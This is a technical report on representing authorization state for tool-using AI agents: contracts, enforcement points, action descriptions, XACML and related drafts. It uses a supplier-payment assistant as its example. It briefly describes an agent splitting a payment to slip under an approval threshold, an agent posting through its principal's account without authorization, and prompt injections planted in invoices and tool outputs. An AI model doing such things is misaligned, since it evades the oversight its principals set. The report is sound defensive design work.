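# Representing authorization state for AI agents: missing, partial and revoked permissions in a tool-action contract

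## What a tool-action contract is, and why allow or deny is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for someone by calling software tools in a loop, reading each result before the next call, until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this definition, with the example of a user who asks for mentions of some event in recent emails and a saved summary. This task takes an email search, a retrieval and a write to storage. Other agents change databases or move money.

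Because the agent chooses its steps as it works, the person who sets the task cannot approve them in advance. Software has to check each step when the agent attempts it, using the rules in a tool-action contract and the current facts in the authorization state. The contract is a machine-checkable statement of what a tool call may do, under which grant of authority, and what must happen when permission is absent, limited or withdrawn. The authorization state includes the grants in force, how much of each limit has been used, and any approvals, expiries and revocations.

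### How a request becomes a payment

For example, a company might use an agent, the accounts assistant, to pay supplier invoices. The assistant may read invoices and pay suppliers on the company's list, up to €1,000 a day in total. Any payment above €300 needs the finance manager's approval. The assistant may not change a supplier's bank details. A clerk asks it to pay three invoices due today, for €250, €400 and €450.

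The request reaches the model together with a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting models to outside software, describes the exchange. The program that hosts the model requests the list from a tool server, which returns a name, description and argument schema for each tool. The model picks one, perhaps `pay_supplier`, and writes a structured call that gives the supplier, amount and invoice number. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text. The host passes the call to the server, the server makes the payment, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. Paying three invoices takes at least three passes through this loop, and more if the assistant has to read them first.

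The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, counting every layer as a principal, from the human user through the agent down to the tool's endpoint.

Two components stand between the model's call and the bank. The enforcement point intercepts the call and describes it to the decision point, which compares the description with the contract and the authorization state and returns an answer. The enforcement point then makes the payment or blocks it. (The standards call these the policy enforcement point, or PEP, and the policy decision point, or PDP.) *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, gives a practical reason to keep the two separate: if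 they merge, the record of what the system decided and what it enforced becomes unreliable, and a later reviewer cannot tell an authorized payment from one that bypassed the check.

The model should not decide whether a tool call is authorized. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic monitor might refuse correctly 99% of the time and still let an attacker through the other 1%. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision. *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has the same rule for the program that runs the tools, under which a proposed call carries no authority of its own.

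*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the two principles behind this arrangement. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority, and it must update any remembered result of an earlier check when the authority changes.

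### Being able to pay and being allowed to pay

Four things can pass for permission: a capability, a credential, a grant and an approval. The €400 payment needs all four.

The capability is the assistant's ability to call `pay_supplier`, a tool that may accept any supplier and any amount. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish this availability from authorization, which governs what the agent is allowed to do with the tool. Hiding tools can enforce only some of the limits on what the agent may do. Model Context Protocol lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. This works well for a tool that changes bank details, because the assistant never needs it. But `pay_supplier` has to stay on the list so that the assistant can pay the €250 invoice, which means the model can also call it for €400.

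In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access, which is almost the opposite of merely being able to call something. The Model Context Protocol text still uses this older sense when it describes a handle, such as the identifier of a shopping basket, as a name and not a capability. It means that knowing the identifier gives nobody a right to the basket.

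A credential is a token, key or password that the assistant presents to the bank. It establishes who is calling and perhaps, in broad terms, which services the caller may reach. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request, because an ordinary scope such as `email.send` does not encode the recipient or the task. A bank token has the same weakness if it covers payments in general and includes neither the €300 figure nor a supplier list. A valid credential can also go on authorizing actions after the purpose behind it has ended, which Bucci and colleagues call "ghost execution".

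The grant is the company's recorded delegation of part of its authority to the assistant, under stated conditions. Here it consists of the supplier list, the daily limit, the approval rule and the ban on changing bank details. Zhou and Zhang add that organisational policy limits how broad a grant can be, so a clerk could not give the assistant a broader one than the company allows.

An approval is an explicit confirmation from an authorized person. When the finance manager agrees to the €400 payment, that payment can go ahead, but the approval does not cover the next one. Zhou and Zhang's definition also includes a confirmation that expands the grant, so a record should show which kind the manager gave. Approving the €450 invoice does not raise the daily limit unless the manager has the power to raise it and says so.

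### A contract under several names

"Tool-action contract" is not a settled term. Much recent work describes a similar idea under another name, and the term sometimes refers to something else.

*Agenra* (2026) has a "task contract" that states which actions may affect which resources, with which arguments and how many times. It checks every effect against both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling set for the application, so if the user permits two messages but the application's ceiling is one, the second message fails. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) builds a "task-level authorization contract" from the user's original request and treats it as an upper bound. Information found later may fill in a detail the user could not have known, such as an object's identifier, but cannot create new authority. The "task-effect contract" in *TraceGrant* (2026) has parts for permission,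 obligation, evidence and completion, so it also covers what must hold after the action. All three closely resemble the contract for the accounts assistant.

Other uses of "contract" are further from the one in this report. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), an "authorization contract" pairs a task with criteria for completing it and a list of actions that fall outside the delegation, and a benchmark scores what an agent did against both. In one case, an agent does the job but also posts a forum reply through its principal's account without authorization. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the word for a request. A planning model that holds no tools submits a goal, a verbatim quotation from the user and some scope fields, and a small trusted model then writes the actual call. The "tool contracts" in *Contract2Tool* (2026) follow the tradition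 of automated planning. They list what a tool requires before it runs and what it changes afterwards, and do not deal with permission.

### What a bare deny hides

Allow or deny is enough for the enforcement point, which only has to send the payment or block it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for an execution control layer, lets an action run if and only if the decision is to permit it.

The difficulty comes after a refusal, because the agent keeps working. In the loop that *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* describes, a denial feeds back into planning, where it may narrow the agent's options, trigger an escalation or lead the agent to try another approach. The right response depends on the reason for the denial, and at least six different situations can produce one.

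| What lies behind the "deny" | In the accounts office | The right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Never allowed | The assistant tries to change a supplier's bank details | Drop the step and tell the person who keeps the supplier records |
| Not yet approved | The finance manager has not answered about the €400 invoice | Ask the manager and hold the invoice |
| A fact is missing | The trading name on the €250 invoice could belong to two suppliers on the list | Establish which supplier it is from a trusted record, then check again |
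| The limit has run out | The assistant has paid €250 and €400, so €350 remains for an approved invoice of €450 | Wait for tomorrow's limit, or ask the company to raise today's |
| The grant was withdrawn | The company ends the assistant's authority to pay at noon | Stop every payment under the grant, report what has gone out, and wait for a new grant |
| The checking service is down | The decision point does not respond | Pay nothing, alert the operator, and repeat the check later |

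A missing fact and a missing approval are easy to confuse because asking a person may resolve either one. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) separates them in a customer-service setting. A customer who gives a reason for cancelling has supplied a fact but has not yet authorized the cancellation. If policy then forbids the action, the system blocks it. Otherwise, the system shows the customer the exact action and asks for a separate confirmation. Similarly, a clerk who tells the assistant which supplier sent the €250 invoice has not approved any action.

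A fixed list of permissions cannot detect a spent limit. Any two of the three invoices fit within €1,000, but together they come to €1,100, so whichever one the assistant tries to pay last will fail. The call for €450 looks the same whether it comes first or last. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an allowlist without memory must return the same decision for the same second action, whether the history before it is safe or unsafe. The finance manager cannot fix this by approving the invoice, and an assistant that reads every refusal as a missing approval will keep asking for one. An invoice can also be blocked for both reasons. Before the manager has reviewed the €450 invoice, it lacks approval and exceeds what is left of the limit, so requesting approval alone would not let the assistant pay it today.

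When a grant has been withdrawn, asking again is wrong for a different reason. An assistant that automatically requests a new grant treats the company's decision as an omission to fix. *Matoi* (2026) requires a new authorization to be an explicit event, never an automatic response to a failed lookup. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) says a policy should distinguish a temporary refusal from a permanent retirement, which matters to whoever has to act next, and identify who can resolve the uncertainty. When a mandatory approval is missing, *SCAFFOLD* prefers the answer "review required before execution", with a denial only if the policy offers no way to obtain the approval.

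Designs that fail closed rightly block an action whenever they cannot check it, but they tend to report an outage as if it were a decision about the payment. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), each agent carries a "passport" with its identity and limits, and the decision is the same DENY whether the passport is invalid, expired or suspended or the policy is unavailable. This stops unauthorized payments but does not show why a payment was blocked. The log entry, as formally defined, does not show this either, since it lists the agent, tool, parameters, decision, time and signature but no reason. In *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, an individual's Internet-Draft that is still work in progress, Saha (2026) advises that a decision point whose own records are unavailable should not report a routine denial, because nobody could then tell a defect from a policy outcome. The accounts office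 needs that distinction to know whether to call the finance manager or whoever runs the server.

A wrong guess can cause worse problems than delay. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools should report ordinary failures, including business-logic errors, in a form that lets the model correct itself and retry with adjusted parameters. This suits a date in the wrong format. But if the refusal of the €400 payment is reported the same way, an obvious adjustment is to make two payments of €200, each below the €300 threshold, and the finance manager never hears of either.

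Some evidence suggests that all-or-nothing refusals reduce how often agents complete the user's task. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the planning model adds work that the user never asked for. Their system, in which the trusted side decides how much of a request to carry out, completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs. A setup with a reviewer who could see the user's intent completed it in 16 of 30. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the reviewer being able to refuse only a whole command, including the part the user wanted. The two setups also differ in other ways, including who writes the tool call, so the figures do not measure how much a better explanation of a refusal would help by itself.

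The list of possible answers can still be short, which helps because every enforcement point has to handle each answer correctly. *Faramesh* deliberately keeps to three, and Saha wants reviewers of the protocol to reject any new answer if an existing one plus a reason code already expresses the behaviour. The decision point's response must distinguish the six situations in the table, but it doesn't need a separate answer for each.

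## Describing the action so that a permission can be checked against it

The model's call for the €400 invoice contains a tool name, a supplier's name, an amount and an invoice number. It does not establish which assistant is calling, which company it acts for, which bank account will receive the money, or whether anyone could get the money back. The enforcement point has to collect these facts and put them into an action description, a structured record that the decision point can compare with the grant. If the description is wrong, the decision point can apply every rule correctly and still permit the wrong payment.

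### The fields

The acting agent and the principal need separate fields because the agent's identity alone may not determine which grant applies. For example, the same accounts assistant might work for two companies in a group, each with its own supplier list and limits.

The operation is what the agent wants to do, described in the vocabulary of the grant, such as "pay an invoice", regardless of the tool's name. The resolved resource is the object the operation acts on, after software has replaced the name in the call with a unique identifier. Recipients are the people or accounts that will receive money or information. They need their own field because an action can involve both a resource and a recipient, as when an email discloses a document to an address.

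The arguments are the values in the call, such as the amount and the currency, and they need a fixed format. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft, requires the host to parse the arguments, rewrite them in a standard format and compute a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes. An authorization tied to the digest of a €150 payout then can't be used for a €1,500 one. When an agent acts by clicking through a web page, Das wants the digest to cover the live values in the form, because the model's account of what it is submitting may be wrong. A digest can only show whether two sets of arguments match, so the decision point needs the amount itself to apply the €300 rule.

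Expected effects are the changes the action will make outside the agent. Das sorts actions into consequence classes, such as informational, financial, communication and physical. A class helps select the rules that apply, but it is too coarse to replace a list of effects because a payment and a change of bank details could both count as financial.

The reversibility field records who, if anyone, can undo the effect and until when. Das's required fields do not include it. Zhou and Zhang observe that a refund may repair an unwanted purchase, but nothing can recall information once it has reached its recipient. With this field, a company could let the assistant schedule payments that can still be cancelled, and require approval only when the money would leave at once.

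The last field identifies the version of the tool definition that the company reviewed. Das also requires the server's identity, so a different server offering a tool with the same name fails the check.

The model should supply as few of these values as possible. It has to choose the supplier, the amount and the invoice. The identities should come from a verified credential, and the effects and reversibility from a reviewed description of the tool. If the model could fill in the reversibility field itself, a sentence hidden in an invoice might cause it to mark an irreversible action as reversible.

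### What a tool's name leaves out

Some tool names reveal almost nothing about the tool's effects. A general web client such as `http_request` takes a method, an address and a body. Depending on the address, it can read today's exchange rate or upload the company's invoices to a stranger's server. If it can use the bank token, it can also make a payment without `pay_supplier` appearing in the log. Permission to call `http_request` is therefore permission for anything that the reachable servers will do with the assistant's credentials. Even if only read requests are allowed, data can still be sent out in the web address itself.

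For a tool like this, the description has to come from the request: where it goes, what it contains, and what the receiving service will do with it. Zhou and Zhang describe one system, ceLLMate, that links high-level actions such as a purchase to the web requests that carry them out. If nobody can supply such a link, it is safer to limit the client to a few known addresses or remove it.

The problem also affects tools with informative names. One message in *Updated COAZ proposal*, a thread on a standards group's mailing list, considers a server with a `get_file` tool. The server could check whether the user may call `get_file` with a certain path, or whether the user may read the object at that path. A rule that protects the object applies whichever tool is used to open it, while a rule about calling `get_file` doesn't cover other tools that can open the same file.

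### From a call to the permissions it needs

Someone has to write the rule that turns a call into a list of required permissions. In *AC4A*, an access control framework for agents (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), the application's developer writes this rule as a permission function, which takes an endpoint's name and the actual arguments and returns a set of permissions sufficient for the call. Each permission pairs a resource with an action. Resources form trees, so permission for a year covers its months.

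Suppose an agent asks for calendar events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. The function might return read permission for January and for February, rounding up to whole months. AC4A then subtracts what the agent already holds, using a second function from the developer:

`resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining`

If the agent holds read permission for January only, February remains and AC4A blocks the call. It allows a call only when nothing remains for any required action. (The deployer can choose what the agent does after a refusal.)

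AC4A cannot check that the permission function is correct. Sharma and Grossman give the case of a function that returns only January for a call that reads through mid-February. An agent with permission only for January would then be able to read the first two weeks of February without permission. Their sample calendar function could make similar mistakes because it infers the action from words in the endpoint's name. It treats a call as a create if the name contains "reserve", "create" or "add", as a change if it contains "update", "edit" or "modify", and as a read otherwise. An endpoint called `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission, and if a developer copied the rule into an accounts system, so would `pay_supplier`. Sharma and Grossman suggest that a cautious function should demand broad permissions for any endpoint it does not recognise.

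SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, derives a contract from the user's request. Each item in the contract has four parts: a permitted type of effect, an operation, a scope (the objects or recipients the operation may reach) and any arguments the user fixed. For the clerk's request, one item might have "money leaves the account" as the effect, "pay" as the operation, the supplier of the second invoice as the scope, and €400 as a fixed argument.

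When SARA reviews a call in full, the call must pass three tests. The operation and target must be within the contract. The objects that the call depends on must come from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Every argument must have support from the user's request, from those earlier steps, or from a default that does not widen the task. If outside content proposed a value as part of an action, the value does not gain support by appearing again later. For example, if an email says "send the payment here" and gives an account number, that number stays unsupported even after the assistant copies it into a note and reads the note back.

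This rule could be awkward in an accounts office, because an invoice is a request from outside to pay a certain sum. The clerk named the three amounts, so they have the user's support. If the clerk had only said "pay today's invoices", SARA might refuse legitimate payments unless the derived contract also accepted the amounts printed on the invoices.

In tests with planted instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, SARA cut the share of successful attacks from 15.79% to 0.06% with GPT-4o-mini and from 33.28% to 0.62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both are small models from earlier generations. The figures measure resistance to hijacking, not how often the derived contract matched what the user meant. Full review begins only after SARA has detected outside content that suggests an action. Until then, calls take the default path, so a mistake the model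 makes unprompted can go through without full review. A clerk's request contains neither the €300 rule nor the daily limit, so the company's grant has to apply as well.

COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", puts the rule in the tool's own definition. It builds on AuthZEN, a standard interface through which an enforcement point queries a decision point about a subject, an action, a resource and a context. In the February 2026 draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), the tool server publishes a mapping alongside the argument schema. Short expressions in the mapping fill in the subject, action, resource and context from the call's arguments and the caller's access token. For `pay_supplier`, the supplier and amount would come from the arguments, and the user's and agent's identities from the token, with the agent's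 identity placed in the context. A tool that copies a file produces two queries, one about reading the source and one about writing the destination, and runs only if both are approved. If an expression fails, the tool does not run.

A mapping can still omit a fact that the permission depends on. In the draft's own example of a funds transfer, the mapping passes on the amount only as a sensitivity, "high" above 10,000 and "standard" below, so a decision point could not apply a €300 threshold. If the mapping declares no action, the tool's name becomes the action, which brings back the weakness of names. The mapping's expressions can also use only the call and the token, so the supplier's resolved record and bank account have to come from somewhere else. The draft tells enforcement points to check that a mapping is well formed, but a well-formed mapping can still misdescribe the tool.

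COAZ is still a draft, but the interface it builds on is final. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) reported the vote in January 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind both, announced on 15 June that COAZ had become an official Working Group Draft. On 31 July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presented two new drafts, a general COAZ Framework and a COAZ-MCP Binding for the Model Context Protocol. The binding gives every protocol method a default mapping, which individual tools can override. Both drafts still had to pass the Implementer's Draft stage before becoming final, so their syntax is likely to change.

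### Keeping the restrictions through translation

A correct policy can lose its restrictions before it reaches the service that acts on it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an assistant to send one summary, S, to Alice. The structured policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential for the mail service that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and delivers whatever the assistant sends, even a message to Bob.

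They express the requirement that this system breaks as a preservation condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) contains every effect that those credentials and rules allow, including effects that no agent has yet attempted. The function α translates each effect into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. Every effect that the credentials and rules allow must, once translated, fall within what the policy permits.

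In the mail case, the controls allow a message containing S to reach Bob's address. α translates this to "send S to Bob". The policy permits only "send S to Alice", so the condition fails even if the assistant never writes to Bob. Observing only the assistant's actions might therefore never reveal the fault. The designer can repair it by adding the content and recipient to the mail service's own checks, or by enforcing them before the request reaches the service.

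The company's bank token has the same defect. The condition can still hold if only the enforcement point has the token and it checks every payment against the grant. But if the assistant can also use the token through `http_request`, the allowed effects include every payment the bank would accept, no matter how strict the check on `pay_supplier` is.

Controls that block every payment satisfy the condition, so a designer has to test separately that permitted payments get through. For a cumulative rule such as the daily limit, the sets must contain whole histories of payments.

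Zhou and Zhang also give three requirements for a program to be able to verify the condition. First, the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must use a formal language simple enough that the program always reaches an answer. Second, if α does not determine which of two suppliers a call would pay, it must include both. Third, there must be no way to bypass the checks. In practice, the result is only as reliable as the effect descriptions, which are hard to confirm when a payment goes through an outside bank whose software the company cannot inspect.

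### The €400 payment, field by field

For the €400 invoice, a complete description might look like this. The identifiers are invented.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | The accounts assistant | Its verified credential |
| Principal | The company | The grant linked to that credential |
| Operation | Pay a supplier invoice | The reviewed mapping for `pay_supplier` |
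| Resolved resource | Invoice 2088, unpaid | The company's ledger |
| Arguments | €400, payable today | The model's call, compared with the ledger |
| Recipient | Supplier record S-117 and the bank account stored in it | The approved supplier list |
| Expected effects | €400 leaves the company's account, and the supplier receives a payment notice | The reviewed description of the tool's effects |
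| Reversibility | The company can cancel until the bank executes the payment; after that it needs a refund from the supplier | The bank's terms |
| Tool definition | Version 3, from the company's usual payment server | The host's record of reviewed tools |

The decision point can now compare the recipient with the supplier list and the amount with the €300 threshold. This payment needs the finance manager's approval, so the decision point checks the authorization state for an approval that matches the invoice, amount and supplier. It also reads the day's spending from the authorization state, because the action description covers only this payment.

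The comparison with the ledger catches errors that a schema cannot. Das notes that a call can satisfy a tool's schema and still pay the wrong vendor. It can also pay the wrong amount, because €4,000 and €400 are both valid numbers.

### How descriptions fail

The row for expected effects relies on what Zhou and Zhang call an effect contract, which lists the resources a tool operation may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make in other systems. The effect contract describes what the tool can do, while the tool-action contract defines what the agent may do with it. An enforcement component could compare the two before allowing a call. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts as a design direction and report no trial of them.

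If an effect contract lists an effect that the tool cannot produce, the decision point may refuse permitted work, and somebody complains. An omitted effect is harder to notice because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose the contract for `pay_supplier` omits that the tool also saves any new account number that comes with a payment. An assistant that is not allowed to change bank details could then change them by making a payment, and the log would contain only an authorized payment. The company would find the unauthorized change only by comparing the supplier records with the log. AC4A has a similar gap for agents that use a browser. Page elements that match no entry in its configuration need no permission, so a button that the developer overlooked stays available.

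A tool can also change after its review. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. In ETDI, one of the systems they survey, providers sign versioned tool definitions, so the host can detect a new definition and withhold the tool until someone reviews it. But the signature does not cover the software behind the definition, so a remote server can change its behaviour without changing the definition, and the first sign may be network traffic to an unfamiliar address. Zhou and Zhang suggest running tools in isolation and comparing their code and network behaviour across versions. If these checks reveal a new effect, the company has to decide whether the existing grant covers it.

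A name can also refer to a different object by the time the action runs. The supplier's name may match record S-117 during the check but another record when the payment server looks it up again, perhaps because someone has merged two entries. The bank statement then shows a payment to an account that nobody approved, even though the name in the log is the approved one. The remedy is to resolve the name once and pass the identifier onward. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that resolves the target before the decision and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object. For a payment, the identifier should fix the bank account as well as the supplier record, because the account in the record can change too.

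### Approving the structured form

The preservation condition takes the approved policy as given, so controls that satisfy the condition will enforce even a wrong policy. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat expressing the user's authorization correctly and preserving it during execution as separate obligations.

The error is likely to occur when a model translates ordinary language into the contract. A director might write, "The assistant can pay suppliers up to €1,000 a day, but check with finance above €300." The model could turn this into a limit of €1,000 a day for each supplier, which would let the assistant pay three suppliers a total of €3,000 a day. It could also apply the €300 threshold to each payment when the director meant each invoice, which would let the assistant avoid the check by splitting the €400 invoice into two smaller payments. Both readings fit the sentence, and software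 that checks only the form of the contract would accept either.

For this reason, a person with authority over the company's money, not the clerk, has to approve the structured version before it takes effect. When a model drafts permissions from a written description in AC4A, the user reviews the draft and can change it before the framework adds it. AC4A can also turn active permissions back into sentences, which are easier to read but may hide the same ambiguity as the original description. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the limits clearly and recording the approved version, so that later checks enforce that version. It would also help to show the director what the draft does with real cases, such as the three invoices due today. A director who skims past "€1,000 per supplier" would probably notice that the draft pays all €1,100 in one day.

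## Choosing the answers a check can return

After the decision point compares the €400 payment with the grant, it must return an answer. A designer can use few decision values beyond permit and deny and attach a reason code to each answer, or use a longer list in which "limit used up" and "approval missing" are separate values.

The enforcement point pays or blocks according to the value. The reason code helps the agent choose its next step and informs whoever reads the log. In AADP, Saha's draft protocol, one decision point may serve many enforcement points, including tool wrappers, protocol proxies and API gateways. Developers have to program and test every extra value in all of them, while an extra reason code adds almost no work.

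Codes are also easier to change than values. The first version of AADP had three codes for limits that had been used up, two of them specific to euros. In the August revision, Saha replaced all three with two codes that fit any unit, though the reference implementation was still sending the old ones. An enforcement point that acts only on the value would have blocked the same payments before and after the revision.

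The case for a longer list is that programmers can ignore reason codes, and software that translates between formats can drop them. Values are harder to overlook, and some compilers reject a program that leaves one unhandled. A distinction should therefore have its own value if overlooking it would make the enforcement point do the wrong thing.

### Four answers in XACML

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for writing and evaluating access policies. Version 3.0, which the standards body OASIS published in 2013, has four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no policy covers the request. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not complete the evaluation, for instance because a fact was missing.

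Version 3.0 also divides Indeterminate into three forms, based on what the unfinished rule or policy could have returned. Indeterminate{D} could only have been a Deny, Indeterminate{P} could only have been a Permit, and Indeterminate{DP} could have been either. The decision point uses these forms when it combines several policies into one answer.

The €250 invoice shows why they are useful. Suppose the company's payment policy permits it, but a separate sanctions rule denies any payment to a supplier in a sanctioned country. The sanctions rule can only deny a payment or not apply. The supplier's record has no country, so the rule returns Indeterminate{D}.

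The final answer depends on the combining rule. Under deny-overrides, one Deny defeats any number of Permits. Under permit-overrides, one Permit defeats any number of Denies. Filling in the missing country both ways gives the result:

| Supplier's country | Payment policy | Sanctions rule | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned | Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit |
| Not sanctioned | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit |
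| Unknown | Permit | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit |

Under deny-overrides, whether the company pays depends on the missing country, so the only accurate answer is that it could go either way. Under permit-overrides, the company pays whatever the country is. This has little to do with the missing fact, because the company would also pay a supplier known to be under sanctions (first row). Permit-overrides suits policies where any one of several permissions is enough, such as a payment that either of two managers may authorize, but it is the wrong choice for a prohibition.

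If the unfinished rule could only have permitted the payment, perhaps because it exempts domestic suppliers from some check, it returns Indeterminate{P}. The payment policy has already returned Permit, so deny-overrides gives Permit whatever the supplier's country is. Without the three forms of Indeterminate, the decision point would have to treat both cases alike and either block a harmless payment or risk allowing a prohibited one.

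### No policy and conflicting policies

None of XACML's four values represents a conflict. If the purchasing department's policy permits a payment and the treasury's policy denies it, the combining rule returns only one of those decisions, without indicating that the policies disagreed.

The philosopher Nuel Belnap devised a four-valued logic for a computer that receives reports from several sources. A statement can be reported as true, as false, as both, or not at all. In access control, these four values become permit, deny, conflict and gap. A conflict means that at least one policy permits the action and at least one denies it, and a gap means that no policy covers it.

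The assistant cannot pay when no policy covers the payment (a gap) or when two policies disagree about it (a conflict), but the repairs are different. After a gap, someone has to decide whether the company wants the action and write a policy for it. After a conflict, two departments have to settle which policy is right, and another policy would only add to the disagreement. Deny-overrides safely turns the conflict into an ordinary Deny, but until a supplier complains, nobody learns that treasury's policy is blocking payments that purchasing has agreed to.

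A conflict is also different from missing information. When the supplier's country is unknown, one policy can't yet return an answer, but it doesn't contradict another policy. Reading the country from a trusted record would let it return one.

The answers "conflict" and "gap" are most useful inside the decision point and in the log. The enforcement point blocks the payment in both cases, so it can receive a deny with a reason code that distinguishes them.

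### When leaving out a fact changes the answer

The sanctions rule returned Indeterminate{D} because the decision point detected that the country was missing. A simpler program would check the blank value against the sanctions list, find no match, and conclude that the rule does not apply. The payment policy's Permit would then become the final decision, and a supplier that might have been refused had its country been filled in would be paid. Anyone who can blank the field can turn a deny into a permit, and that may include the supplier who fills in the registration form.

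The wording of a rule can decide whether a missing value is allowed or refused. In the example refund policy in *Before the Tool Call*, one rule refuses a payment if its currency is not on the list of supported currencies. A blank is not on that list, so on a plain reading the rule refuses it. A sanctions rule lists forbidden countries instead, so it treats a blank like a country that is not sanctioned. A list of what is allowed is therefore safer when a value is missing, but a company cannot always choose, since governments publish sanctions as prohibitions.

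The general requirement is that the decision point should permit an action on incomplete facts only if it would permit the action however the missing facts turned out. If F is the set of known facts and F′ is any complete set that agrees with F, then:

permit(F) only if permit(F′) for every F′

The €250 payment fails this check under deny-overrides and passes it under permit-overrides, as the table showed. Carrying out the check literally can take a lot of computation, because ten missing yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible completions.

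Evaluating each rule once and combining the results takes less computation, but it can block actions that should be allowed. For example, one rule might permit payments to domestic suppliers and another might permit payments to foreign ones. Every supplier is one or the other, so the payment is allowed whatever the country is. But if the country is missing, each rule returns Indeterminate{P}, and combining the two results never gives a Permit. This is usually acceptable for payments, because someone has to look up the country but no money goes to the wrong place.

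*SCAFFOLD*, a conceptual proposal about when an agent may reuse a tested skill, handles uncertainty earlier. It marks each piece of evidence as applicable, not applicable or unknown, and unknown evidence never counts in favour of an action. A failed test that no longer applies as support is still kept as a possible objection, so a policy cannot make an action look better supported by filtering out unfavourable results. With the country unknown, this scheme would send the €250 payment for review, assuming the company's policy treats a missing country as serious enough to prevent direct payment.

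### The sets that agent designs use

Designs made for agents differ in how many answers they return and in where they put the explanation.

| Design | Answers | Where the explanation goes |
|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN | True, false | An optional context object beside the answer |
| *Before the Tool Call* | ALLOW, DENY, ESCALATE | A reason code and a sentence for people |
| *SCAFFOLD* | Allow, deny, test/review | The policy should identify who can resolve the uncertainty |
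| ToolFence's monitor | Allow, deny, send a missing permission to review | A denial returned to the agent, with a proposal number if a review is possible |
| ToolFence's judge | Allow, deny, and in one mode "needs evidence" | A reason of at most 25 words, and sometimes the name of a tool that reads the missing fact |
| AADP | `permit`, `deny`, `propose`, `dry_run`, `observe`, `replay` | Exactly one of twelve standard reason codes, or a vendor's own |

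AuthZEN, the interface that COAZ builds on, has the smallest set of answers, true and false. *XACML 3.0 Profile of OpenID AuthZEN 1.0*, an unfinished working document, maps the four XACML decisions onto these two. By default, Permit becomes true and the other three become false, which the document calls "deny bias". An unknown country, a missing policy and a plain refusal then look identical unless the context object distinguishes them. The document has headings for obligations and advice but no rules under them yet. Until those rules are written, a translator could turn "permit, provided the payment goes out before noon" into "true" and lose the condition.

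The document also lets an administrator change the mapping so that NotApplicable becomes true. That might suit a decision point that holds only a few prohibitions and is meant to allow everything else. It would be dangerous for the accounts assistant. If the payment server gained a tool for setting up direct debits and nobody had written a policy for it, the assistant could use the tool immediately.

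In *Before the Tool Call*, ESCALATE means that a person has to approve the action, but the reference software does not implement it yet. In the published algorithm, rules can only deny. ESCALATE comes from a single approval setting in the agent's passport, which the algorithm reads after all the rules have passed. As written, the algorithm would escalate every payment that satisfies the rules, including the €250 one, but the company wants approval only above €300.

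*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns the user's request into a set of narrow permissions before the agent reads any outside content. An ordinary program, the monitor, then checks each call against them. It allows a call that a permission covers and denies one that breaks a permission's terms, for example by changing the recipient. If no permission covers the call, the monitor can refer it to a separate model, the judge, which receives the request but not the surrounding conversation. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it again.

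An experiment suggests that this third outcome is worth having. Li and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, on a benchmark that attacks agents through tool outputs and stored memories. Under attack, the agents completed 44.3% of their tasks with the review in place, 35.8% when a missing permission always meant refusal, and 40.1% with no defence. Attacks succeeded about equally often with the review (5.1%) and with automatic refusal (4.8%). The comparison removes the whole process of granting new permissions, so it shows the value of having a way to review missing permissions, whatever the answer is called. Li and colleagues also found that an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious step look necessary, and the judge may then approve too broad a permission.

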